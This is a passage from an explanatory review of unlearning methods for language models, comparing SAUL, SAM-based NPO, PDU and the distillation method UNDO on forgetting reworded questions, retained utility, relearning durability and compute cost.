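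The threshold may cause some of the remaining damage. If the forget loss is the usual average per token, a value of 10 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.005% for each correct token. A model retrained without the invented authors would still assign much higher probabilities to the tokens in fluent sentences about them. Choi and colleagues say they aim to forget no more than necessary, but matching retraining would presumably require a much lower threshold. Where a retrained model is available, its forget loss would be a natural starting point.

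On Zephyr-7B, SAUL scored 0.542 on MMLU and Fan and colleagues' method scored 0.414, with both close to guessing on the hazardous questions. Choi and colleagues caution against attributing this gap to the controller alone. Judging by their settings, they seem to have tested Fan and colleagues' method as SAM combined with RMU. That combination scored 0.57 on MMLU in Fan and colleagues' own test, but left accuracy on the biology questions at 34%. Pushing that accuracy down to 26% may explain much of the drop in MMLU.

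### Whether smoother weights widen forgetting

Choi and colleagues also provide the most direct test of whether weight smoothing extends forgetting to new phrasings. They told a language model to reword every TOFU question, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure, and used the rewordings only for testing. The table includes versions of SAUL without some of its parts. PDU also has a controller, but it limits the damage to retained performance instead of setting a target for forgetting.

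| Version | Utility, original questions | Utility, reworded questions | Forgotten facts still given, reworded questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.9 | 69.5 | 50.0 |
| Full SAUL | 72.8 | 62.9 | 1.5 |
| No SAM on the forget loss | 66.0 | 61.7 | 1.0 |
| No controller | 57.3 | 51.4 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 61.2 | 49.1 | 0.5 |
| PDU | 66.2 | 56.1 | 36.7 |

SAUL forgot the facts in their reworded form, but SAM wasn't the reason, because the versions without it forgot them at least as well. The forget set has 40 questions and Choi and colleagues ran each version five times, so the percentages for the four SAUL versions correspond to three, two, two and one leaked answers out of 200. SAM could still have a small effect that this experiment didn't detect, since there was almost nothing left for it to improve.

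PDU would be a better starting point for such a test. After PDU, the model still revealed 8.3% of the forgotten facts on the original questions and 36.7% on the rewordings, so the forgetting clearly failed to extend to rewordings. If adding SAM to PDU's forget loss lowered the rate on the rewordings without changing the rate on the original questions, that would be good evidence that smoothing the loss over the weights helps forgetting extend to rewordings.

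SAM did seem to help retention when the controller was present. Utility on the original questions was then 6.8 points higher with SAM than without it. Without a controller, SAM lowered utility by 3.9 points. This fits the idea that smoothing prolongs forgetting and that something therefore has to stop it. The 6.8-point difference may not be due to SAM alone, because the version with a controller but no SAM used a threshold of 30 instead of 10.

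Choi and colleagues say that smoothness over the weights doesn't by itself imply resistance to altered prompts or to attempts to recover what was forgotten. Their main evaluation also has no relearning test, so it doesn't show whether SAUL keeps the durability that Fan and colleagues introduced SAM to achieve.

### Damaging the weights and distilling

SAM searches for a more durable solution close to the original weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) argues that durable forgetting requires moving much further from them.

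In one experiment, a model with 100 million parameters was trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. The first model was then trained to imitate the reference until their outputs were almost identical on both languages. When both models were afterwards trained on Korean, the first learned it much faster than the reference. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. A model can therefore match a retrained reference's outputs and still hold in its weights the ability it was supposed to forget.

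Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, uses it to make ordinary unlearning more durable:

1. Unlearn with an existing method. The result is the teacher, with weights $\theta_u$.
2. Make a damaged copy by shrinking the weights and adding random noise $N$, so that the copy's weights are $(1-a)\theta_u + a\,b\,N$.
3. Train the copy to imitate the teacher until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain data.

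The setting $a$ controls the amount of damage to the weights, and $b$ controls the amount of noise. With $a = 0$ nothing changes, and with $a = b = 1$ the copy starts from random weights. Unlike noise on hidden states, this noise is meant to destroy any knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer appears in its outputs. Distillation then rebuilds only the behavior found in those outputs.

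The noise may not be essential. The amount of damage $a$ affected durability much more than $b$ did, and in the hazardous-knowledge tests Lee and colleagues set $b = 0$, which shrinks every weight without adding noise.

#### Durability and compute

More damage made forgetting more durable, but recovery took more compute. For forgetting Korean, durability rose roughly in line with compute, and even $a = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For forgetting multiplication and division, durability improved clearly only from about $a = 0.55$. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, while using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires finding all the unwanted material.

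Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with SAM after 40 and 500 steps of relearning. SAM's forgetting was considerably weaker after 500 steps, while UNDO at $a = 0.6$ stayed closer to the retrained model. But UNDO needs far more compute, because it repeats a large part of the original training. Fan and colleagues' NPO runs took only 125 steps, and SAM adds one gradient computation to each step.

UNDO's advantage was less clear on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues used it with $a = 0.25$ to try to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B. Forgetting became more durable, but MMLU fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between durable forgetting and retained knowledge. They suspect they distilled too little, since the text they used amounted to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. More compute might recover the lost performance, but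 this experiment doesn't show how much would be needed.

If a developer already plans to distil a model into a new one, unlearning before distillation takes little extra compute and gives much of the benefit. Otherwise, SAM is the less compute-intensive choice if delaying relearning is enough.

Distillation doesn't fix unlearning that fails on reworded questions. The student copies the teacher's answers, so if the teacher still states a fact when a question is phrased a certain way, and the distillation data include similar text, the student can relearn it. An operator should therefore test the teacher on reworded questions before distilling.
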